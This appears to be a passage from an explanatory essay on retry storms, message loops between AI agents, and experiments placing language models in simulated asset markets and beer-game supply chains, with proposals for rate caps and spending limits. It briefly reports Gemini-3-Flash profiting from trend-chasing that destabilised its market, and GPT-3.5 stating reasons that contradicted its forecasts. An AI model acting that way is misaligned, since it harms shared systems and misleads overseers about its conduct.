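The retries in a storm may also come from inside the overloaded system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a case in the company's Northern Virginia data centres. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a software defect deleted the Internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

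One of the dependent services manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It must renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and it can't start new virtual machines on a server without a valid lease. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable, so at 2:25 the service began to re-establish them. There were so many that attempts timed out before the service could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

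The manager made no progress until engineers intervened at 4:14. They limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 all the leases were back, three hours after the original fault was fixed. AWS attributes the faster processing to the restarts. The limit on incoming work may have kept the queues from filling again, but it could not have removed the attempts already waiting in them. The limit also meant that customers continued to receive "request limit exceeded" errors, and AWS did not fully remove the limits until 1:50 p.m.

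The backlog set off another loop that morning. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, removed them after each failure and restored them after each pass. This put more load on the health-check system and delayed its checks, so it withdrew more capacity. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 by switching off the automatic withdrawal.

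To weaken the health-check loop, AWS announced a step-size limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove. For the lease manager, it announced only additional tests of the recovery process. It also plans to limit the rate of incoming work to the system that distributes network settings, based on the length of that system's queue. Unlike a fixed rate cap, this limit tightens as the backlog grows.

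### Four attempts at each of three layers

Large services consist of layers that pass requests down to one another, and each layer may have its own retry rule. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, gives an example with three layers above an overloaded database. The program in the user's browser calls a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which calls the database. Each of the three layers allows four attempts.

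1. The user clicks once, and the browser sends up to four requests to the frontend.
2. The frontend makes four attempts for each of them, so the backend receives 16.
3. The backend makes four attempts for each of those, so the database receives 64.

Each team's limit is reasonable, but the limits multiply like the booksellers' price factors. Waiting longer between attempts does not lower the total if the database stays overloaded. At 100 clicks a second, the database eventually receives 6,400 requests a second, whether the retries follow after one second or one minute. Longer waits help when the overload is short, because the database may recover before the later attempts are due.

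Google recommends that only the layer immediately above the overloaded one retry. If the backend has used up its attempts, it returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error, and the layers above pass the failure on. The database then receives four requests per click instead of 64.

Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers if its normal load is below a certain threshold. If capacity does not deteriorate, the threshold is the capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load. The table shows the result for the server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 700.

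| Retry rule | Largest load | Normal load at which recovery is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited retries | No limit | None |
| Four attempts at each of three layers | 44,800 | Below 16 |
| Three attempts at one layer | 2,100 | Below 333 |
| Two attempts at one layer | 1,400 | Below 500 |
| Retries of at most 10 per cent at each of three layers | 932 | Below 751 |
| Retries of at most 10 per cent at one layer | 770 | Below 909 |

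With a normal load of 700, only the 10 per cent limits guarantee recovery. A system above its threshold may still recover if the disturbance is small. Running every server below a third of its capacity would be expensive, so operators usually accept some risk. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to help engineers predict the conditions that make a particular service vulnerable.

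### Queueing, dropping and retry budgets

A server that accepts at most 1,000 requests a second can put the excess in a queue. If 1,400 arrive each second, the queue grows by 400 a second. After 7.5 seconds it contains 3,000 requests, so a new request waits three seconds. If the senders give up after three seconds, the server spends all its time on requests that nobody is waiting for. Every request now fails and causes a retry, so queueing has raised the gain to 1.

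For steady traffic, Google recommends short queues that hold at most half as many requests as the server has workers. The server can also handle the newest requests first or discard those whose deadline has passed. Longer queues work better for bursty traffic, because the server can catch up between bursts.

Reducing new requests may not help once a long queue has formed. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter in which waiting requests filled a service's memory. The service then spent more time clearing memory and less time on requests, so the queue grew. Engineers cut the load, but the share of successful requests kept falling even after the load was more than 20 per cent below its pre-peak level. The share eventually stopped falling, but it stayed below its target until they restarted the service.

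The server can instead drop the excess. If rejections take almost no work, it immediately rejects 400 of the 1,400 requests and still completes 1,000. With unlimited retries, the average gain is 0.29, because 29 per cent of the requests fail and come back. Dropping requests does not lower the gain any further, since the sender controls whether to retry. However, Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, notes that rejecting a request for a simple memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it, so rejections alone can overload a server.

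Google therefore also drops requests before they leave the sender. Each sender counts how many requests it has tried to make in the past two minutes and how many the server has accepted. Once the first number is twice the second, the sender begins to reject some of its own requests. The server then typically rejects one request for each one it accepts. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, the server rejects only one for every ten it accepts, but the senders take longer to detect that it has recovered. Google generally prefers the ratio of 2.

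A retry budget limits the gain directly. Google allows at most three attempts per request, but with that limit alone the load could still nearly triple if most requests failed. It also lets each sender retry only while retries make up less than 10 per cent of its requests. With both limits, the load rises to about 1.1 times the original. A message then causes at most about 0.1 new messages on average, however many fail.

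The 10 per cent limit also prevents some useful retries. If only a few of a service's servers are overloaded, a retry will probably reach one with spare capacity. But if 30 per cent of the servers fail, the limit allows retries for only about a third of the failed requests, and the other users see an error even though most servers are working.

Google also suggests a limit of 60 retries a minute for each server process. This rate cap applies only to retries, so ordinary requests still get through. However, a thousand processes can still send 60,000 retries a minute between them. A percentage limit would keep retries to the same share of traffic regardless of the number of processes.

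A rate cap on all requests may fail once servers have begun to crash. In Google's example, a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second starts to fail at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 is not enough, because the few servers still running can't handle it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000, a tenth of what a cap set at the normal capacity would allow.

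A cap can end a retry storm if operators base it on what the service can handle at the time. The mobile game Pokémon GO suffered such a storm when players' phones began to retry at the same moments. According to High Scalability's *Case Study Pokémon GO on Google Cloud Load Balancing*, Google's engineers first added capacity for the game at the entrance to their network, but the game's own servers kept timing out. The engineers then limited the traffic they passed to those servers, which allowed Niantic, the game's developer, to restore normal operation and add more servers. Niantic later changed the phones' software to wait longer after each failure and to randomize the waits, which curbed the simultaneous retries.

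### When agents answer each other

Programs built on language models can form a message loop even when nothing has failed. If two agents have instructions to answer every message, a polite reply from one is a new message for the other. The gain is 1, and the conversation continues until something interrupts it. If one agent always replies and the other replies 90% of the time, a conversation lasts ten exchanges on average. If the second agent replies 99% of the time, the average rises to 100 exchanges.

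If a platform caps these agents at 100 messages an hour in total, the result depends on the gain and on what the platform does with messages over the cap.

| New messages per message | Excess messages wait in a queue | The platform drops excess messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The loop dies out | The loop dies out |
| 1 | The loop never ends | The loop ends if it reaches the cap |
| 2 | 100 messages an hour, and the queue grows by 100 an hour | 100 messages an hour without end |

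With a gain of 1, the agents have only one message at a time to answer, so dropping it ends the conversation. Agents that reply every ten seconds reach the cap within 17 minutes, but agents that reply once a minute never reach it and can exchange 1,440 messages a day indefinitely. With a gain of 2, dropping half the messages leaves enough to keep the loop at its ceiling. If the excess messages are queued instead, the backlog remains after someone has corrected the agents' instructions. After a day it contains 2,400 messages, which take another day to deliver.

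GitHub, a platform for software development, lets developers run language-model agents that respond to events such as a new comment or bug report. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that an agent's comments and bug reports normally appear under the account of GitHub's automation bot, whose posts can't start another run. Agents posting through that account therefore can't trigger one another, so the gain of that loop is zero and no rate cap is needed to stop it.

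The rule does not cover every loop. If an outside company's bot replies to the agent's comments from its own account, its reply may start a new run, and the agent's next comment may prompt another reply. A person who replies to the agent can also start a run, but people usually stop replying sooner than programs do.

GitHub provides separate ways for agents to pass work on, either by assigning a task to another agent or by starting another workflow. By default, each run may do either only once. GitHub is concerned that one run could start three agents, each of which starts three more. After five rounds, this would produce 364 runs, including the first, compared with six under a limit of one.

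But a limit of one assignment per agent still allows a gain of 1, so the chain doesn't grow but may never end. It stops only if an agent has no more work to pass on or another control stops it. Developers can also raise the limit. If they set it to three and agents use half of their permitted assignments on average, the gain is 1.5 and the number of agents grows again.

GitHub enforces a ten-second delay between assignments and a five-second delay between workflow starts. These delays spread out the load but do not lower the gain. They apply only when one run makes several assignments or starts, so they apparently have no effect at the default limit of one.

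An optional rate cap limits how often a user may trigger a workflow, for example to five times an hour, and cancels any run above the limit. If a chain has only one run at a time, cancelling that run ends the chain. But if each run takes 15 minutes, the chain never exceeds four runs an hour, so a cap of five never stops it. By default, the cap also exempts everyone with permission to change the project's files. GitHub gives no figures on how often any of these controls has stopped a loop, so the documentation shows which problems the designers were worried about but not how well the controls work.

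A chain with a gain of 1 therefore needs a budget for the whole chain, because GitHub's default limit of 20 minutes per run does not prevent a thousand runs in succession. GitHub also offers a deadline, such as 48 hours after the trigger, but if each new run counts as a new trigger, the deadline resets every time.

Google's servers avoid this problem by passing the time limit along with the request. If a server has 30 seconds to answer and uses seven of them before it calls another, the second server gets 23 seconds. Google also attaches a count of the sender's previous attempts to each request. Agents could similarly attach a counter to their messages, increase it by one with each reply, and stop at ten. This would also cut off a useful conversation that needed an eleventh message, so the agent that reaches ten should refer the matter to a person before it stops.

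## Language-model agents in laboratory markets and supply chains

Counting messages is enough to describe a retry storm, but in a market the size of each reaction also matters. Eisen could work out the booksellers' rules because each one was a single multiplication. Language models have no such formula, so researchers put several into a simulated market or supply chain and estimate from their behaviour how strongly they react to one another. In the experiments described here, each agent acts once per round, which amounts to a strict, uniform rate cap.

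### Markets in which the average forecast sets the price

These experiments copy earlier ones with people. In 2008, the economist Cars Hommes and three colleagues asked groups of six people to forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds. Participants earned more the closer their forecasts were, and they never saw each other's. A computer set each round's price at

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

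where 3 is the average dividend and 5 per cent the interest rate. Price and forecast agree only at 60, the asset's fundamental value. No forecast could exceed 1,000, but participants learned this only if they tried. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three rounds. By that measure, five of the six groups produced one.

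A year later, Heemeijer, Hommes and two colleagues compared two kinds of market. Under positive feedback, as in share trading, a one-unit rise in the average forecast raises the price by 20/21, or about 0.95. Under negative feedback, as in the cobweb market, the same rise lowers the price by that amount. Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60 and include small random disturbances.

If everyone forecast the last price, the gain would be +0.95 in the positive-feedback market and −0.95 in the negative-feedback market, and a deviation would halve about every 14 rounds in both. When people made the forecasts, prices settled faster than this under negative feedback. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that they typically settled within ten rounds, whereas under positive feedback they fluctuated for much longer, in some groups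 until the end.

Partial adjustment could explain some of this difference. If each person forecasts the midpoint between the last price and their own last forecast, the gain under negative feedback is 1 − 0.5 − 0.476, or about 0.02, and the deviation disappears almost at once. Under positive feedback, the same rule gives a gain of 0.98, so the deviation lasts even longer than before.

### Forecasts that continue the last change

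Participants in the positive-feedback market also followed trends. Suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus s times its last change, and the price moves by b for each unit of the average forecast. The deviation from equilibrium in round t is then

x(t) = b · [x(t−1) + s · (x(t−1) − x(t−2))].

The price depends on the last two rounds, so this equation has two eigenvalues, and the product of the eigenvalues is b·s. When b is below one and s is positive, the market is stable if b·s is below one and unstable if it is above one. Here b = 20/21, so the limit for s is 1.05. For the strengths in the table, the price swings in long waves, and each round multiplies the size of the wave by the square root of b·s.

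| Strength of extrapolation, s | b·s | Factor per round | Size of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Halves every 3 rounds |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Halves every 28 rounds |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stays the same |
| 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.11 | Doubles every 6 or 7 rounds |

The clock time between rounds appears nowhere in the condition, so a rate cap alone leaves a market with s at 1.3 unstable.

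However, a cap could change s if it made agents look further ahead. Participants in the 2008 experiment had to forecast two rounds beyond the last price they knew. A participant who expects the last price change to repeat in both rounds has an s of 2, which makes b·s 1.9, and the deviation soon grows by about 80 per cent a round. Forecasting the same way but only one round ahead gives an s of 1 and a stable market. The German petrol stations may have reacted similarly when the noon rule made them set a price for a whole day.

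### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the two-market experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, again for 50 rounds. They ran the models in March and April 2024 with nearly the same instructions that people had received. Each agent saw all past prices and its own past forecasts. The researchers varied how random the agents' output was and how many of their own earlier answers, including the reasoning, they could reread.

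When the models could reread three earlier answers and randomness was high, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle under negative feedback and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings that resembled bubbles. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it could reread only its last answer, so stability depends on the operator's settings as well as the model.

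The researchers then fitted a forecasting rule to each agent, combining the last price, the agent's own last forecast, the value 60 and the last price change. For people, the average coefficient on the last price change was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under positive feedback, GPT-4's coefficients were close to the human ones and GPT-3.5's were higher.

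A coefficient of 0.67 is well inside the stable range, yet prices in the human markets kept fluctuating. Random disturbances start new swings, and the average coefficient hides the strongest trend followers. The fitted coefficients range only from −1 to 1, so for agents who otherwise rely on the last price, b·s cannot exceed 0.95. But at that limit a swing takes 28 rounds to halve, which is more than half of the 50-round experiment. Over that period, a market just below the stability threshold looks much like one just above it.

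The reason GPT-4 settled so fast under negative feedback is less clear. The paper calls the models naive in one place, meaning they repeat the last price, and more obstinate than people in another, meaning they stick to their own last forecast. If they only repeated the last price, a deviation of 20 would still be about 11 after 12 rounds. Some obstinacy, which works like partial adjustment, fits the observed speed better.

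GPT-3.5's written reasons are also a poor guide to its behaviour. One price bubble among GPT-3.5 agents stopped growing when a single agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though that agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further. Researchers should therefore estimate an agent's gain from the numbers it submits rather than its explanations.

### Bubbles among fifteen models

Saxena and colleagues put 15 newer models into the 2008 market. The table shows some of their results. We calculated the peak prices from the deviations they report.

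| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Rounds from start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – |

These figures give a rough estimate of the gain. Assuming a bubble starts from a deviation of 10, the deviation grew by a factor of about 1.3 per round among people and about 2 among Qwen3-14B agents. A different starting point would change both numbers somewhat, but the gap would remain. Each round among Qwen3-14B agents would have to last more than twice as long as a round among people for their bubbles to take the same number of hours. A platform that chose its cap for human traders would therefore have less time than it expected.

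Markets did not become steadily calmer as model ability increased. Seven models, most of them small or older, formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts. Bubbles came mainly from mid-ability models, which could extrapolate an accelerating trend but did not work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models stayed at or very near 60.

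This calm may partly reflect their training data, which would not include a published result for a real market. Given only the instructions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified the experiment and its main result. But o3 did too and still formed a bubble in every run, so recognition alone does not prevent one.

The researchers also mixed six models in one market, only two of which formed bubbles in single-model markets. Bubbles appeared in 52 per cent of 50 mixed runs, some after 25 quiet rounds. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall over 20 rounds in both single-model and mixed markets.

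In theory, steady forecasters can stabilize such a market. If three of the six agents always forecast 60, they halve b, and b·s falls from 1.9 to 0.95 even if the other three extrapolate fully. This lowers the reaction weight across the group rather than in each agent's rule. But when Saxena and colleagues separately placed GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash with five trend-following Qwen3-14B agents, both soon began to follow the trend because forecasting 60 earned them little.

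GPT-5 Mini switched to blending the trend with more cautious estimates, and the average bubble took 9.2 rounds to form instead of 6.6. Gemini-3-Flash switched to trying to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned 535 points a round, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. An agent's feedback gain therefore depends on the other agents in the market, and an agent can profit from behaviour that makes the market less stable.

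### Why fewer orders can mean larger swings

In a supply chain, each firm's orders are its supplier's demand. Swings in orders tend to grow from the shop back to the factory, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang named several causes in 1997, including order batching, in which a firm lets its needs build up and orders less often.

Suppose a shop sells four cases of beer a week. If it orders every week, its supplier receives orders for four cases each week. If it may order only once every four weeks, the supplier receives weekly orders for 16, 0, 0 and 0 cases, although customers still buy four a week. The standard deviation of weekly orders rises from zero to 6.9 cases.

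The timing of orders can cancel the effect or make it worse. If 100 such shops spread their orders evenly over the four weeks, the supplier receives orders for 400 cases every week. If a platform renews every shop's allowance on the same day, the supplier may receive orders for 1,600 cases in one week and none in the next three. Ordering caps should therefore renew at different times for different shops.

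A longer wait also requires more stock. Suppose each firm keeps enough for three weeks of its latest demand and immediately orders whatever it lacks. When customers start to buy eight cases a week instead of four, the shop needs 12 more in stock on top of the eight it sells, so it orders 20. The wholesaler's demand rises by 16, so it orders 68. Each firm's orders rise by four times as much as its demand. If a cap on ordering forces each firm to hold six weeks' stock, they rise by seven times as much.

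Order smoothing reduces the factor. The firm still orders what it has sold, but adds only a fraction of the missing stock each week. The next table shows each firm's first order after the same change in demand.

| Firm | Orders all missing stock at once | Orders a quarter of it each week |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 20 | 11 |
| Wholesaler | 68 | 16 |
| Distributor | 260 | 25 |
| Factory | 1,028 | 42 |

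This is partial adjustment, and it suits supply chains because their swings overshoot. After ordering far too much, a firm orders little or nothing until it has sold the surplus. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a supply-chain simulation package, uses a rule of this type and cites earlier work showing that smoothing lowers the peak but makes stocks recover more slowly. In the example, a firm that closes a quarter of the gap each week still has about a third of the gap left after four weeks.

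### Language models in the beer game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each place one order a week. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Players often forget beer already on its way and order it again.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured amplification as the standard deviation of demand at one firm divided by that at the firm it supplies. All five models tested amplified variation in demand: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Gemini had the highest ratios, 19.2 and 28.6. When the agents could also see information about their partners, Qwen's ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7.

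GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero with the same information, apparently because it copied its partners' actions. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a firm that orders the same amount every week also has a ratio of zero, even if it runs out of stock.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found much weaker amplification. They told the agents how customer demand varied and ran each arrangement 32 times, with 20 rounds per run. The variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain, equivalent to a rise of 32 to 35 per cent in standard deviation. The two studies differ in their models, demand and measures, so neither number measures the gain of language models in general.

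| Model in all four roles | Median order variance | With shared stock information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Customer demand had a variance of 6.7. The models that reason at greater length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, varied their orders less but still amplified the variation in demand. A simple formula that adjusted stock to recent demand produced no statistically significant amplification. Jiang and colleagues consider the formula too rigid to imitate people, but a firm that only wants steady orders might prefer it to a language model.

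Amplification occurs even when customer demand is constant. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) held demand at four cases a week and ran the same agents repeatedly. The agents' orders differed from run to run, and the differences grew towards the factory and from week to week. Small random differences in one order change the stocks and shipments that later orders respond to.

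The researchers tried to remove this randomness by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but this did not help. They think the model lacks a stable rule for managing stock and overreacts to unfilled orders, so more answers repeat the same mistake.

A limit on each agent's total spending worked better. It lowered average costs by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent with GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper gives a reduction of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another. In the second comparison, the limit was twice total customer demand, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell by 45 per cent. Because the limit applies to total spending, it works however fast an agent spends. But someone has to estimate demand first, and a limit that is too low would stop a firm from meeting a real increase in demand.

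Long and colleagues changed the agents' reactions directly by training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games, with one shared model learning from the results of all four firms. Average costs fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the supply chain performed worse than it had without training. Independent firms would therefore have to share their experience for this to work, and competitors may refuse.

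None of these beer-game studies tested a limit on how often agents may order. They show that large swings can occur when agents order once a week, and that changes to information, spending or training can reduce them. The argument against relying on a cap in supply chains comes from the arithmetic of batching and stock, not from a trial with language models. The models named in this section all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

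### Slowing agents or limiting their reactions

The main reason to slow AI agents down is to give people time to notice and stop a failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists the risk that oversight becomes overloaded before humans can intervene. It makes no policy recommendations, but it distinguishes three settings that differ in who can act: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or the agents meet on the open Internet with nobody in charge.

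A single organisation has little need for caps, because it can retrain its agents, rewrite their instructions or replace them with a formula. Caps are more attractive on a platform that many organisations share, because the platform can count actions without knowing an agent's model or instructions. The cap still applies after an agent's operator changes the model, or when an agent starts to follow a trend because its neighbours do.

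A cap also gives a person time to halt the market and find out which agents are driving a swing. The platform can get this delay without estimating the gain.

A trading platform can measure an agent's gain without seeing the rule the agent follows. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted their coefficients using only prices and forecasts, and a platform already records prices and orders. The platform could estimate how much each agent buys after a price rise, then require the agents that react most strongly to trade in smaller amounts.

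Such estimates can mislead because agents who respond to the same news can appear to respond to one another. They can also be too imprecise. If the estimated s is 0.95 with a margin of error of 0.2, the venue cannot tell which side of the threshold the market is on. A test among copies of one model can also mislead, since Gemini-3-Flash stayed at 60 throughout such a market.

Collecting the data also takes time, and if the venue needs 50 rounds, a swing with s at 1.3 grows about 200-fold in the meantime. It is better to test agents in a simulated market first, with the mix of models they will meet, and to repeat the test when that mix changes.

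The venue can also limit reactions without measuring them. A supply platform could reject any order more than 25 per cent larger than the orders the firm has just received. If customers buy eight cases a week, this rule limits the factory's first order to about 20 cases, compared with 1,028 in the example without smoothing. A spending limit is simpler to check. These rules act on transactions, so the platform doesn't have to inspect a model either, and rate caps largely lose their main practical advantage.

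Enforcing the 25 per cent rule requires more information than enforcing a cap, because the platform must see the orders a firm receives as well as those it places. The rule would also delay a firm with good reason to restock quickly, such as after a fire or a failed delivery. The platform could let a person approve orders in such cases, and a cap on approval requests would keep the agents from overwhelming that person.

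On the open Internet, an operator can evade a rate cap by running more agents, and can evade a spending limit by dividing a large order among them. A platform cannot enforce either limit on an operator unless it can tell which agents belong to that operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.
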